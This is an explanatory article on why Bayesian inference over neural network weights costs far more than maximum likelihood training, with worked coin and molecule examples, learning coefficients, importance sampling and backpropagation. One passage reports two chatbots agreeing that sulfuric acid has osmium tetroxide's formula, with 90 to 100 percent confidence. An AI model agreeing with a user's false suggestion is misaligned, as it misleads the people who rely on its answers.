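# Why Bayesian Inference Scales Poorly to Large Neural Networks and Datasets While Maximum Likelihood Does Not

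## One best set of weights or a distribution over all of them

Maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference are two ways of learning a model's adjustable numbers from data. Maximum likelihood looks for the single setting of those numbers that makes the observed data most probable. Bayesian inference works out how probable every setting is given the data, then predicts by averaging over all of them, weighted by those probabilities. Statisticians routinely use both on small models, but engineers rely almost entirely on maximum likelihood for large neural networks, the kind behind chatbots and image recognition. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that one family of Bayesian methods is ready for much wider use, but even they say that its current applications typically involve only millions of adjustable numbers. The version of the language model Llama 3 that they discuss has eight billion.

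### What a setting of the weights claims

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by an adjustable number, adds up the results together with one more adjustable number, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. All of these adjustable numbers together are the weights. We write w for one complete list of them and d for how many there are. In *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), Radford Neal describes a modest example, a network with d = 17,457 that uses 1,776 measured features of a molecule to predict whether it will produce a certain biological response. The training data are 3,000 molecules.

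Once an engineer has fixed the layout of the layers, w determines every output the network can give. This is why one setting of the weights counts as one hypothesis about the data. Take the smallest possible case, a network with one input x and one weight w, whose output is the probability that a molecule is active:

P(active) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))

If w = 1, molecules with a high x are probably active, and if w = −1, they are probably inactive. Suppose the laboratory has tested two molecules, an active one with x = 2 and an inactive one with x = −1. Setting w = 1 gives these results probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73, or 0.64 jointly. Setting w = −1 gives them 0.12 and 0.27, or 0.03 jointly. The results are therefore about twenty times as probable under w = 1 as under w = −1. A setting of the weights in Neal's network is the same sort of claim about molecules, but it consists of 17,457 numbers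 instead of one.

The 0.64 is a likelihood, meaning the probability that a given setting of the weights assigns to the observed data. Call the data D, and let them consist of n examples, each an input x with its correct output y. If the examples are independent of one another, the likelihood is a product with one factor per example:

p(D | w) = p(y₁ | x₁, w) × p(y₂ | x₂, w) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

Such products quickly become too small to handle. Grosse, in *Lecture 7*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, takes 100 flips of a fair coin: any particular sequence of results has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The natural logarithm of that number is −69.3, which is far easier to work with, and logarithms also turn the product into a sum. Reversing the sign gives the log-loss:

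loss(w) = −log p(y₁ | x₁, w) − log p(y₂ | x₂, w) − … − log p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

Maximum likelihood means choosing the w with the lowest log-loss. Engineers who minimise the training loss of a classifier or a language model are doing maximum likelihood.

### The Bayesian recipe

Bayesian inference treats w itself as something to be uncertain about. It needs a prior, p(w), which is a probability distribution over the weights, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule then combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over the weights after the data:

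p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The denominator is the evidence, also known as the marginal likelihood. It is the likelihood averaged over the whole prior:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) · p(w) dw

Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. To predict the output y′ for a new input x′, one takes the prediction of every setting of the weights and averages them, each counted by its posterior probability:

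p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, w) · p(w | D) dw

This is the Bayesian model average. Both integrals run over every possible value of every one of the d weights.

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation is a popular compromise that avoids both integrals by finding only the peak of the posterior. The evidence is the same for every w, so the peak can be found by maximising likelihood times prior. This adds one term, −log p(w), to the loss, and the training objective in *Encoding the latent posterior of Bayesian Neural Networks for uncertainty quantification* (2020) has this form. If the prior is a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, the extra term is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Engineers call this penalty weight decay and routinely use it to keep weights small.

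Many ordinary networks therefore already have a prior of sorts, but they have no posterior. Like maximum likelihood, MAP returns one list of d numbers, with no record of how many other lists would have done nearly as well.

### A coin with three possible biases

For a simple enough model, the whole calculation fits in a small table. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and we have no reason to favour any of the three, so each has a prior of one third. Ten flips give seven heads. If the probability of heads is 0.7, the likelihood of that particular sequence is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.00222. The likelihoods for the other two probabilities are calculated the same way.

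| Bias | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.000075 | 0.000025 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.000977 | 0.000326 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 1/3 | 0.002224 | 0.000741 | 0.68 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.00109, which is the evidence. Dividing each entry in that column by the total gives the posterior.

Maximum likelihood picks the bottom row and predicts heads on the next flip with probability 0.70. The Bayesian model average uses all three rows, which gives 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.7, or about 0.63. The average is closer to 0.5 because, after only ten flips, there is still a 30% chance that the coin is fair. MAP also gives 0.70 because the priors are equal, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.63 comes entirely from averaging.

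With more data the difference goes away. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the posterior probability of a bias of 0.7 is above 0.999, and the two predictions agree to three decimal places.

The evidence can also be used to compare whole models, such as the three-row model and a model with only one row, a fair coin. On seven heads in ten, the three-row model's evidence is 0.00109 and the fair-coin model's is 0.00098. The three-row model is barely ahead, even though its best row makes the data more than twice as likely as the fair coin does. On five heads in ten, the fair-coin model is ahead, 0.00098 to 0.00060, because the three-row model spreads some of its prior over biases that fit this data worse.

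The table had three rows, but a real coin could have any bias between 0 and 1, which would take infinitely many rows. This case is still easy, because Grosse shows that if the prior is a beta distribution, the whole sum can be worked out exactly with algebra. If the prior treats all biases as equally likely, the average predicted probability of heads is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). Seven heads in ten flips gives 8/12, or about 0.67.

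Summing over infinitely many settings of the weights is manageable when a formula gives the total. Neural networks have no such formula, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the posterior intractable for all but the simplest networks. Without a formula, the settings have to be scored one by one, and a network of any practical size has too many to go through.

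### What the average is for

The Bayesian average captures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and would shrink with more data. A network trained by maximum likelihood has a single setting of the weights. Its output probabilities can express uncertainty from noise in the world, such as the randomness of a flip when the coin's bias is known to be exactly 0.7, but they cannot express doubt about whether 0.7 is the right bias. In the Bayesian average, that doubt appears as disagreement among settings that all fit the data reasonably well. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the line between epistemic uncertainty and noise depends on the choice of model, so it is not a fixed property of the data.

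*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the University of Groningen, describes a model that learns a sine curve from examples between −π and π. Outside that range, its predictions go wrong. A good model's error bars widen there, so the user can see where to stop trusting it.

The same need exists in systems that people use every day. In January 2024, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024, *Position*) asked two chatbots about the chemical formula of sulfuric acid. Both agreed with the suggestion that it was the formula of osmium tetroxide, one with a stated confidence of 100% and the other with 90%. A chatbot's stated confidence is a different quantity from the spread of a posterior, so the example illustrates the need better than the remedy.

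The other traditional reason for averaging is to protect against overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training data and then does badly on new cases. In Grosse's example, a coin lands heads twice in two flips. Maximum likelihood puts the probability of heads at 1, so a single tail later gives an infinite loss. The averaging formula above puts the probability of heads at 3/4.

Neal makes the corresponding argument for neural networks. Most real problems need a network with more than three or four units, but fitting a large network to limited data by maximum likelihood should lead to drastic overfitting. Around 1990, engineers dealt with this by keeping networks small, adding weight decay or stopping training early. With Bayesian averaging, the size of the network should not matter, provided that the model and prior are sound.

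This argument has held up less well than the one about uncertainty. Neal himself describes modern practice as using much larger networks, much more data and training on mini-batches (small random parts of the data), and then asks why it works. Engineers found that they could train enormous networks by something close to maximum likelihood without the disastrous results the argument predicts, so they had much less reason to take on the extra computation of Bayesian inference.

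### Where Bayesian neural networks came from

MacKay (1991), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, applied the Bayesian framework to neural networks to compare architectures, choose the amount of weight decay and put error bars on both weights and outputs. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), MacKay showed that the evidence automatically penalises overcomplex models, as in the fair-coin comparison. Buntine and Weigend, in *Bayesian Back-Propagation*, also interpreted the penalty term in the loss as a prior. These early calculations replaced the true posterior with a bell curve around one good setting of the weights and, according to *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018), were feasible only for small and shallow networks.

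Neal instead drew samples from the posterior itself. The results appeared in Neal's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1994), and then in a 1996 book of the same title. Large networks did well on small data sets with this method, and Neal concluded that there was no need to limit a network's complexity to suit the amount of data.

The thesis also described two difficulties. A prior over weights has no obvious relation to what anyone knows about the problem, and integrating over the posterior takes a lot of computation. Thirty years later, Papamarkou and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers who advocate more Bayesian deep learning, still list choosing the prior and computing the posterior as its main challenges and name scalability as the major obstacle to wide adoption.

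Yet the two methods can use the same network and examples, and both score a setting of the weights with the same likelihood. The question is which steps of Bayesian inference become impractical as d and n grow, and why maximum likelihood never needs them.

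## The cost of scoring hypotheses one by one

The most direct way to apply Bayes' rule is to extend the coin table: list every hypothesis, score each one against the data, and divide by the total. Every setting of the weights has to make a prediction for every example, so

cost = (number of settings) × (n examples) × (cost of one prediction)

The coin table had three settings and ten flips, which comes to 30 predictions.

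Most of this takes little computation. A simple network makes a prediction with roughly one multiplication per weight, so scoring one setting of the weights in Neal's molecule network takes about 3,000 × 17,457, or 52 million, multiplications. A laptop does that in a fraction of a second, and the time grows in proportion to the number of molecules.

The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of weights. If we try only ten values for each weight, one weight gives ten settings, two give 100, and 100 give 10¹⁰⁰. A billion computers that had each scored a billion settings a second since the Big Bang would have scored about 4 × 10³⁵, enough for a network with 35 weights. Going from 100 to 200 weights squares the number of settings, whereas doubling the data only doubles the time it takes to score each one.

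Maximum likelihood would scale no better if engineers scored hypotheses one by one, because they would have to fill in every row of the table to find the one with the highest likelihood.

### Random draws in place of a grid

Nearly all the settings in such a grid fit the data so poorly that they add almost nothing to the average. An obvious improvement is to draw settings at random from the prior and weight each by its likelihood. The average likelihood of the draws estimates the evidence, and the weighted average of their predictions estimates the Bayesian model average.

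The number of draws needed now depends on how often a draw lands on a setting that fits well, and no longer directly on d. If such settings have total prior probability p, it takes 1/p draws on average to get one, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six.

If a setting's average loss per example is worse than the best setting's by ε, its likelihood on n examples is e^(−nε) times the best setting's. With 10,000 examples and an ε of 0.01, that factor is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Only settings within roughly 1/n of the best average loss matter, so the range of settings that matter shrinks as the data grow.

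The coin shows how fast. After 100 flips, we can usually place a coin's bias to within about 0.05, and after 10,000 flips to within about 0.005. A hundred times more data narrows the range tenfold, so the width of the range is proportional to 1/√n. If a model has d weights and the data narrow each of them in this way, the well-fitting region holds a fraction of the prior of roughly

(1/√n)^d = n^(−d/2)

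With d = 100 and n = 10,000, this is 10⁻²⁰⁰, so we should expect to need about 10²⁰⁰ draws. That is more than the 10¹⁰⁰ settings in the grid because ten values per weight was too coarse for this much data. A grid fine enough to separate the settings that 10,000 examples can distinguish needs about 100 values per weight, which also gives 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ settings.

### Why networks have more good settings than this

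The n^(−d/2) rule holds for regular models, in which different weights always give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction around the best setting. Neural networks are singular, meaning they break these conditions. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output.

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out the corresponding rule for singular models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with two losses, each a function of two weights. When the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc with area proportional to ε. When the loss is w₁² × w₂⁴, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the low-loss settings form a cross along the two axes, with area proportional to ε^(1/4). Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the disc's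 area 10,000-fold but the cross's area only tenfold.

In general the low-loss region shrinks as ε^λ, apart from a slowly varying logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. It equals d/2 in a regular model and is smaller in a singular one. Setting ε to 1/n gives a cost of about n^λ draws. The same exponent appears in the evidence. If w* is the best setting, then for large n

−log p(D) ≈ loss(w*) + λ log n

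The second term is the complexity penalty that MacKay found in the evidence, and it approximately equals the logarithm of the number of blind draws.

Mathematicians know λ exactly for very few kinds of network. One is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. Lau and colleagues restate Miki Aoyagi's formula for its λ. A network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs has 20,000 weights, so d/2 is 10,000. If the pattern it has to learn depends on only ten combinations of the inputs, the formula gives a λ of about 3,988. The table compares the costs for 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

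| Model | d | λ | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc-shaped region | 2 | 1 | 10⁴ |
| Cross-shaped region | 2 | 1/4 | 10 |
| Regular model | 100 | 50 | 10²⁰⁰ |
| Linear network, if it were regular | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| Linear network, actual | 20,000 | 3,988 | 10¹⁵⁹⁵⁰ |

Because this network is singular, blind drawing needs some 24,000 orders of magnitude fewer draws, but it is still infeasible. With 10,000 examples and 10³⁵ draws, it would work only if λ were below about nine. Adding layers lowers λ further, but for this pattern the formula never gives a value below 950.

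For the networks used in practice, λ is uncertain. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding λ generally takes mathematics specific to each model, and derives upper bounds for one simple family. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ by sampling weights near those of a trained network. On linear networks with up to 100 million weights, their estimates closely matched the known values.

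In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues checked such estimates on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values and recorded when the loss had risen by 0.5. By their theory, a network with a smaller λ should tolerate coarser rounding. Over much of training, the number of values a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ (R² = 0.98). This is good evidence that the estimates rank networks sensibly, but it does not give the true λ of a large language model, which Urdshals and colleagues say nobody knows.

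### How much the data teach

A more general result does not depend on whether the model is regular. Drawing from one distribution and reweighting the draws to represent another is called importance sampling, and the scheme above is a case of it, with the prior as the source and the posterior as the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of draws needed is about

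exp(KL(posterior ‖ prior))

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior at each setting, averaged over the posterior. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. For the coin with three possible biases, the divergence after ten flips is 0.39 nats and exp(0.39) is 1.5, so a handful of draws is enough. Each additional nat of divergence multiplies the number of draws needed by about 2.7.

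The theorem is useful when the log-ratio stays close to its average over the posterior. If the log-ratio typically varies by s, then exp(KL + a few times s) draws are enough and exp(KL − a few times s) are too few. For the regular model with 100 weights, the leading term of the divergence is 50 × log 10,000, or 460 nats, and s is about 7. The number of draws needed is therefore about 10²⁰⁰, give or take a few orders of magnitude. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines the condition for estimating the probabilities of rare events.

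Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the draws are necessary by considering the quantity that is hardest to estimate, which for Bayesian inference is the evidence. With far too few draws, the estimated evidence will almost certainly be much too low. This failure is hard to notice because draws that all miss the well-fitting region can give similar values, and Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that the spread of the sample is an unreliable guide to whether the estimate has converged. In the weighted average, the least bad draw gets nearly all the weight, so the result is close to the prediction of one poor network.

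### The chance of drawing a trained language model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure the prior mass for a version of the Pythia language model with 31 million weights. Their prior was the distribution from which the model's starting weights are drawn.

They began at the trained weights, picked a random direction, and moved along it until the model's predictions differed from the original's by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. This gave the distance in that direction to the edge of the region where the model behaves almost identically. They repeated this for many directions, converted the distances into a volume, and weighted it by the prior. The test text was 20 passages totalling about 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

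Scherlis and Belrose estimated that a random draw from the prior has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the region. They compare this to correctly picking one particular atom out of the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

The number is almost certainly too pessimistic. It works out to about 39 bits per weight, but computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits or fewer. Rounding a model to 32 bits hardly changes its behaviour, so guessing each weight to that precision should be enough. Part of the excess could come from weights that training moved far into the tails of the starting distribution, where random draws seldom land. The method also tends to underestimate volume, as Scherlis and Belrose explain.

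The underestimate comes from the shape of the region. In d dimensions, the volume depends on the distance to the edge raised to the power d, so a few long directions can hold nearly all of it. Suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions reaches twice as far in one direction out of every thousand. Each long direction then counts for 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, times as much as a typical one, and a sample of 100 directions will probably miss them all. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by using statistics from training to sample long directions more often, which raised their estimates. The chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so their figure is a lower bound on the probability, and they say it is unclear how close it is to the truth.

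The estimate also covers only the region around one trained network, but the posterior includes every setting that fits the text well. Some of the other settings produce exactly the same outputs, because a layer's hidden units can be reordered along with their weights without changing the result. A layer with 1,024 hidden units has 1,024! orderings, or about 10²⁶⁴⁰, so a hundred such layers would add only 264,000 to an exponent of 360 million.

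A looser standard helps more. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume grew roughly as the tolerance raised to the power d/2, so going from 0.01 to 1 nat would remove about 31 million zeros and leave about 330 million. There may also be a great many networks that fit the text equally well but behave differently from this one, and nobody has counted them. But for 10³⁶ draws to be enough, the figure of 330 million would have to be too large by a factor of about ten million.

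### When random guessing worked

Some researchers have trained networks on very small problems by choosing the weights at random. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used a method they called Guess and Check. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, tested whether the network classified all the training images correctly, and started again if it did not. The networks that pass this test are exact samples from a Bayesian posterior whose likelihood is one for a perfect fit and zero otherwise.

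The network was a version of LeNet, an early image classifier, with more than 10,000 weights. It had to distinguish two kinds of image, such as two handwritten digits, after seeing between 2 and 32 training examples. Chiang and colleagues showed that some settings of its weights classify all the training images correctly and get all 10,000 test images wrong. But at matched levels of training loss, the settings found by guessing did about as well on new images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method. SGD repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good solutions take up more room among the possible weights than bad ones.

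Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the starting weights Chiang and colleagues used made SGD stop improving too early. In telling 0s from 7s with 16 training examples, guessing reached 82.8% accuracy on new images, SGD with those starting weights reached 83.6%, and SGD with standard starting weights reached 96.3%. Random draws from this posterior were therefore decent classifiers but clearly worse than well-trained networks.

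Their measurements also show that when data are scarce, the number of random draws needed to fit them depends mainly on the amount of data and only weakly on the number of weights, d. A classifier that labels images by coin flips gets n two-way labels right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 images and 1 in 4.3 billion for 32. When Peleg and Hein widened their networks, starting from one with 269 weights, the chance that a random draw fitted the data stayed about the same, although adding layers lowered it. The n^(−d/2) rule applies when there is plenty of data for each weight. For 32 images and 10,000 weights, it would predict about 10⁷⁵²⁶ draws, which is far too many.

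The full set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images in ten classes, so random labels would all be right about once in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ attempts. Random networks can do better than random labels because many of them compute simple functions. But the number of networks that must be tried still grows exponentially with the number of images, so Peleg and Hein had to limit their experiments to a few dozen images.

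*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) shows that the number of examples Guess and Check needs to predict well depends on the negative logarithm of the probability that a random draw from the prior behaves exactly like the true rule behind the data. If that probability is 10⁻²⁰⁰, its negative natural logarithm is only about 460. A few thousand examples could then be plenty to learn from, but finding a good setting by guessing would still take around 10²⁰⁰ attempts.

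### Guided methods escape these numbers

All these counts assume that no guess depends on the results of earlier guesses. For their larger tasks, Chiang and colleagues used searches that did build on earlier results. One changed a single weight at a time, and another looked for improvements near the best setting so far. Neither used gradients, and both could handle more images than guessing could.

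Some models need no search, however small the region of good settings is. Linear regression predicts an output from a weighted sum of the inputs. With 100 weights and 10,000 examples, blind drawing would take about 10²⁰⁰ attempts to find a good setting. But if the prior and the noise are both bell curves, a formula gives the exact posterior in about 10⁸ multiplications, which takes a laptop less than a second.

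Scoring every possible setting of the weights is therefore infeasible for any network of useful size, but this does not prove that Bayesian inference is infeasible. Neural networks have no formula that gives the posterior directly, but a computer can work out which small changes to any setting of the weights would lower the loss. Maximum likelihood training uses this information, called the gradient, to find one good setting, and the better posterior samplers use it to move among many.

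## Why maximum likelihood training stays affordable

The gradient used in training has d entries, one for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases.

### One training step

The one-weight molecule model's gradient is a single slope, so we can follow its training by hand. Suppose training starts at w = 0, where the model gives every molecule a 50% chance of being active.

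1. Draw a mini-batch. Here it consists of the two tested molecules, the active one with x = 2 and the inactive one with x = −1.
2. Predict. Both molecules get a probability of 0.5.
3. Compute the loss. The average of −log 0.5 and −log 0.5 is 0.693.
4. Find the slope. For this model, one example's slope is (predicted probability − outcome) × x, where the outcome is 1 for active and 0 for inactive. The two slopes are −1 and −0.5, which average −0.75.
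5. Move the weight against the slope. With a step size of 1, w goes from 0 to 0.75.

The loss is now 0.294. A second step takes w to 1.09 and the loss to 0.198.

Training a network with billions of weights repeats the same five operations. The fourth looks like the obstacle because it requires a slope for every weight, and there is no short formula for these slopes.

### Every slope for the price of a few predictions

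A simple way to estimate the slope of the loss with respect to one weight is to increase that weight slightly and calculate the loss again. Doing this for all d weights takes d + 1 evaluations of the loss, including one at the current weights. For the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, at one second per evaluation, a single training step would take about 250 years.

Backpropagation finds all d slopes together. For example, a calculation might multiply four weights, 2 × 3 × 4 × 5. The computer first works forwards, keeping the intermediate results, 6 and 24, on the way to the answer, 120. Then it works backwards. The last operation was 24 × 5, so the slope for the 24 is 5, and the slope for the weight 5 is 24. The 24 came from 6 × 4, so the slope for the weight 4 is 5 × 6 = 30, and the slope for the 6 is 5 × 4 = 20. The 6 came from 2 × 3, so the slope for the weight 2 is 20 × 3 = 60,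 and the slope for the weight 3 is 20 × 2 = 40.

With four weights, using a forward and a backward pass saves almost no multiplications over working out each slope separately. With 1,000 weights, working out the slopes separately takes 998,000 multiplications, while the two passes together take 2,995, about three times as many as computing the answer alone.

The same holds for any calculation made of simple operations. The mathematician Yurii Nesterov, whose work Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues survey in *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), helped prove the general theorem in the 1980s. If a program computes the loss in T operations, computing the loss and its whole gradient takes at most C × T operations, where C does not depend on the number of weights. This is because the backward pass handles each link between operations only once. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*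 (2015) puts C below six and typically between two and three, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five as a common figure. For Neal's network and its 3,000 molecules, the full gradient takes something like 160 million multiplications by backpropagation, against about 900 billion by testing each weight separately.

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up memory. Gasnikov and colleagues describe storing these results as the bottleneck in training large networks. Engineers reduce memory use by storing only some of them and recalculating the rest.

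Second derivatives take much longer to compute than first derivatives. They describe how the loss curves, and they form a d × d table that standard methods take about d times as long as one evaluation of the loss to fill in. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the table would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

Backpropagation lets maximum likelihood avoid the exponential amount of computation that blind guessing requires, but Bayesian methods can use backpropagation too. Maximum likelihood needs fewer computing resources than Bayesian inference because it can use less accurate gradients and has to store less.

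### Rough slopes are good enough

The full gradient is the average of the slopes from all n examples. A mini-batch gives the average from B examples picked at random. Over all the batches that could come up, the mini-batch slope averages out to exactly the full slope, which makes it an unbiased estimate. Its typical error is

error ≈ s / √B

where s is the amount by which the slope varies from one example to another. The formula does not contain n. A batch of 100 gives the slope to within about a tenth of s whether the data set has 3,000 examples or 3 trillion. An exact gradient on a million examples would take as much work as 10,000 such batches.

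An epoch, one pass through all the data, takes n predictions and their backward passes, which is about as much computation as scoring two to six settings of the weights. Six draws would be almost useless in a blind search that needs 10²⁰⁰. With gradients, a million examples and batches of 100, the same computation allows 10,000 successive improvements to the weights. The computation per epoch is proportional to d × n, so doubling both the network and the data quadruples it. Total training computation still grows quickly, but not exponentially in d.

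Mini-batch errors matter less because they don't accumulate. Suppose the loss is w²/2, so its slope at w is w. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w by 0.9. If a bad batch pushes w away from the minimum, 90% of that error is left after the next step and less than 1% after 44 steps. Each new batch adds its own error, so w keeps jittering around the minimum, and engineers lower the step size towards the end of training to reduce the jitter. The same errors do more harm in posterior sampling, where the spread of the weights is part of the answer.

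Training also never requires computing the evidence, which is the same for every w and so does not affect the slopes. Gradient-based samplers avoid computing it for the same reason. But a sampler has to visit many settings of w in the right proportions before its average is reliable, whereas maximum likelihood training can stop at one.

After maximum likelihood training, an engineer has to keep only one setting of the weights. At two bytes per weight, the eight billion weights of Llama 3 8B take up 16 gigabytes. Training needs a few more numbers per weight, but the engineer can discard them afterward. Averaging over 100 posterior samples would require storing 1.6 terabytes of weights, and every prediction would take 100 times as much computation.

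### When the posterior narrows to a point

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the classical statistical explanation for why a single parameter setting should be good enough to use. According to *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019), Laplace had the idea in the early nineteenth century, and Bernstein and von Mises published the first explicit versions in 1911 and 1931.

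In a regular model with enough data, the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on the maximum likelihood setting. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) gives the formula for its covariance, which describes the width of the bell in every direction:

covariance = (1/n) × I(w₀)⁻¹

Here w₀ is the true setting, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the expected loss curves at w₀. For a coin with a bias of 0.7, I is 1/(0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.8, so the standard deviation of the posterior is √(0.21/n). When n is large, averaging over the posterior gives almost the same prediction as using its centre, as the two coin predictions showed after 100 flips.

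When a model has many weights, the theorem needs far more examples (n) than weights (d). Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, proved that n far above d² is enough for generalised linear models, which include the molecule formula extended to many inputs. The best earlier result required n far above d³. The requirement varies between models. Panov and Spokoiny (2013), in *Finite Sample Bernstein*, give an example where the theorem fails once n falls to around d³.

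Neural networks are far from meeting these conditions. If Katsevich's condition applied to them, Neal's network would need far more than 300 million molecules, but it had only 3,000. Llama 3 would need far more than 6.4 × 10¹⁹ tokens, so ten trillion tokens would be too few by a factor of more than six million.

The theorem would not apply to neural networks even with unlimited data, because they are singular. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) points out that the Gaussian approximation holds only for regular models, and *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) describes the posterior of a singular model as "decidedly not Gaussian". For example, with the cross-shaped loss w₁² × w₂⁴, the posterior stays stretched along both axes however much data we collect.

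*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes whole curves and surfaces of parameter settings that compute the same function. Averaging over these settings doesn't change the predictions, because they all make the same ones. Averaging matters when settings agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere, and large networks have such settings too. Chiang and colleagues found some that classified every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. So for large networks, the classical theorem gives no reason to expect one trained setting to predict as well as the average.

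### Data that never repeat

*Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) gives a newer argument that does not assume a narrow posterior. It considers training for a single epoch, which uses each example only once. Developers often train large language models this way, or nearly so, because they do not have enough compute to go through all their text twice.

Aitchison begins by explaining why ordinary training overfits. A network gets the lowest possible loss on a fixed data set by putting all its probability on the answers that happened to occur. Engineers want to minimise the test loss, which is the loss on new data from the same source. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because nobody knows the source exactly. Bayesian decision theory therefore averages the unknown test loss over the posterior, and the prediction that minimises this average is the Bayesian model average.

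Training for a single epoch is another way to optimize the same objective. Each example is a new sample from the data distribution, and the current weights do not depend on it, so the gradient of its loss is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true test loss. In a second epoch, the estimate is no longer unbiased because the weights already depend on the example, so its loss will tend to be lower than a new example's.

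A coin has landed heads twice. The model is P(heads) = 1/(1 + exp(−w)), and training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.5. One pass over the two flips raises P(heads) from 0.5 to 0.62. A thousand passes raise it to 0.999, close to the maximum likelihood answer of 1.

The idea had appeared earlier in *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019), which also pointed out that when data do not repeat, the average training loss over recent batches is approximately the test loss. Aitchison adds the connection to Bayesian averaging and concludes that explicitly Bayesian methods should bring no benefit in pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text. Aitchison is nonetheless one of the researchers who joined Papamarkou in calling for more Bayesian deep learning.

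As evidence, Aitchison cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. One model is weak evidence, especially since OpenAI has not published how often GPT-4's training repeated its data.

The argument also supports a weaker claim than its title, because an unbiased slope means that training heads towards a low test loss but does not determine how low that loss will get with the available data. If the coin came from a bag in which all biases are equally common, the best possible prediction after two heads is the Bayesian average of 0.75, whereas the single pass gave 0.62. Averaging could therefore still get more out of the same examples. The stronger reason to avoid it in pre-training is probably the computation it requires, which a developer could use on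 more text or a larger network.

Some repetition of training data is hard to avoid. Web text contains many copies of the same passages, and developers often train for several epochs on the much smaller data sets used in later stages. Aitchison accepts that Bayesian methods remain useful where good performance takes several epochs.

Calibration is also an average over the kind of data used in training, so a well-calibrated model can still be confidently wrong about rare or unfamiliar inputs, like the sine-curve model outside its range. Single-epoch training produces only one setting of the weights, so it gives no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Aitchison still regards Bayesian inference as essential in science and statistics, where researchers want to know how much uncertainty finite data leaves.

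### Both problems are hard in the worst case

Optimisation and Bayesian inference are both hard in the worst case, so we can't explain the difference by calling optimisation an easy problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem.

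Training even a tiny neural network is NP-hard. Blum and Rivest studied networks with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs only 0 or 1. According to *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), they proved that it is NP-complete (NP-hard, with solutions that are quick to check) to decide whether any weights classify a given set of examples correctly. For a single unit, however, *Deep learning* (2021) notes that a standard method quickly finds a perfect fit whenever one exists. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) extends the hardness result to more modern networks, even when the number of inputs is fixed.

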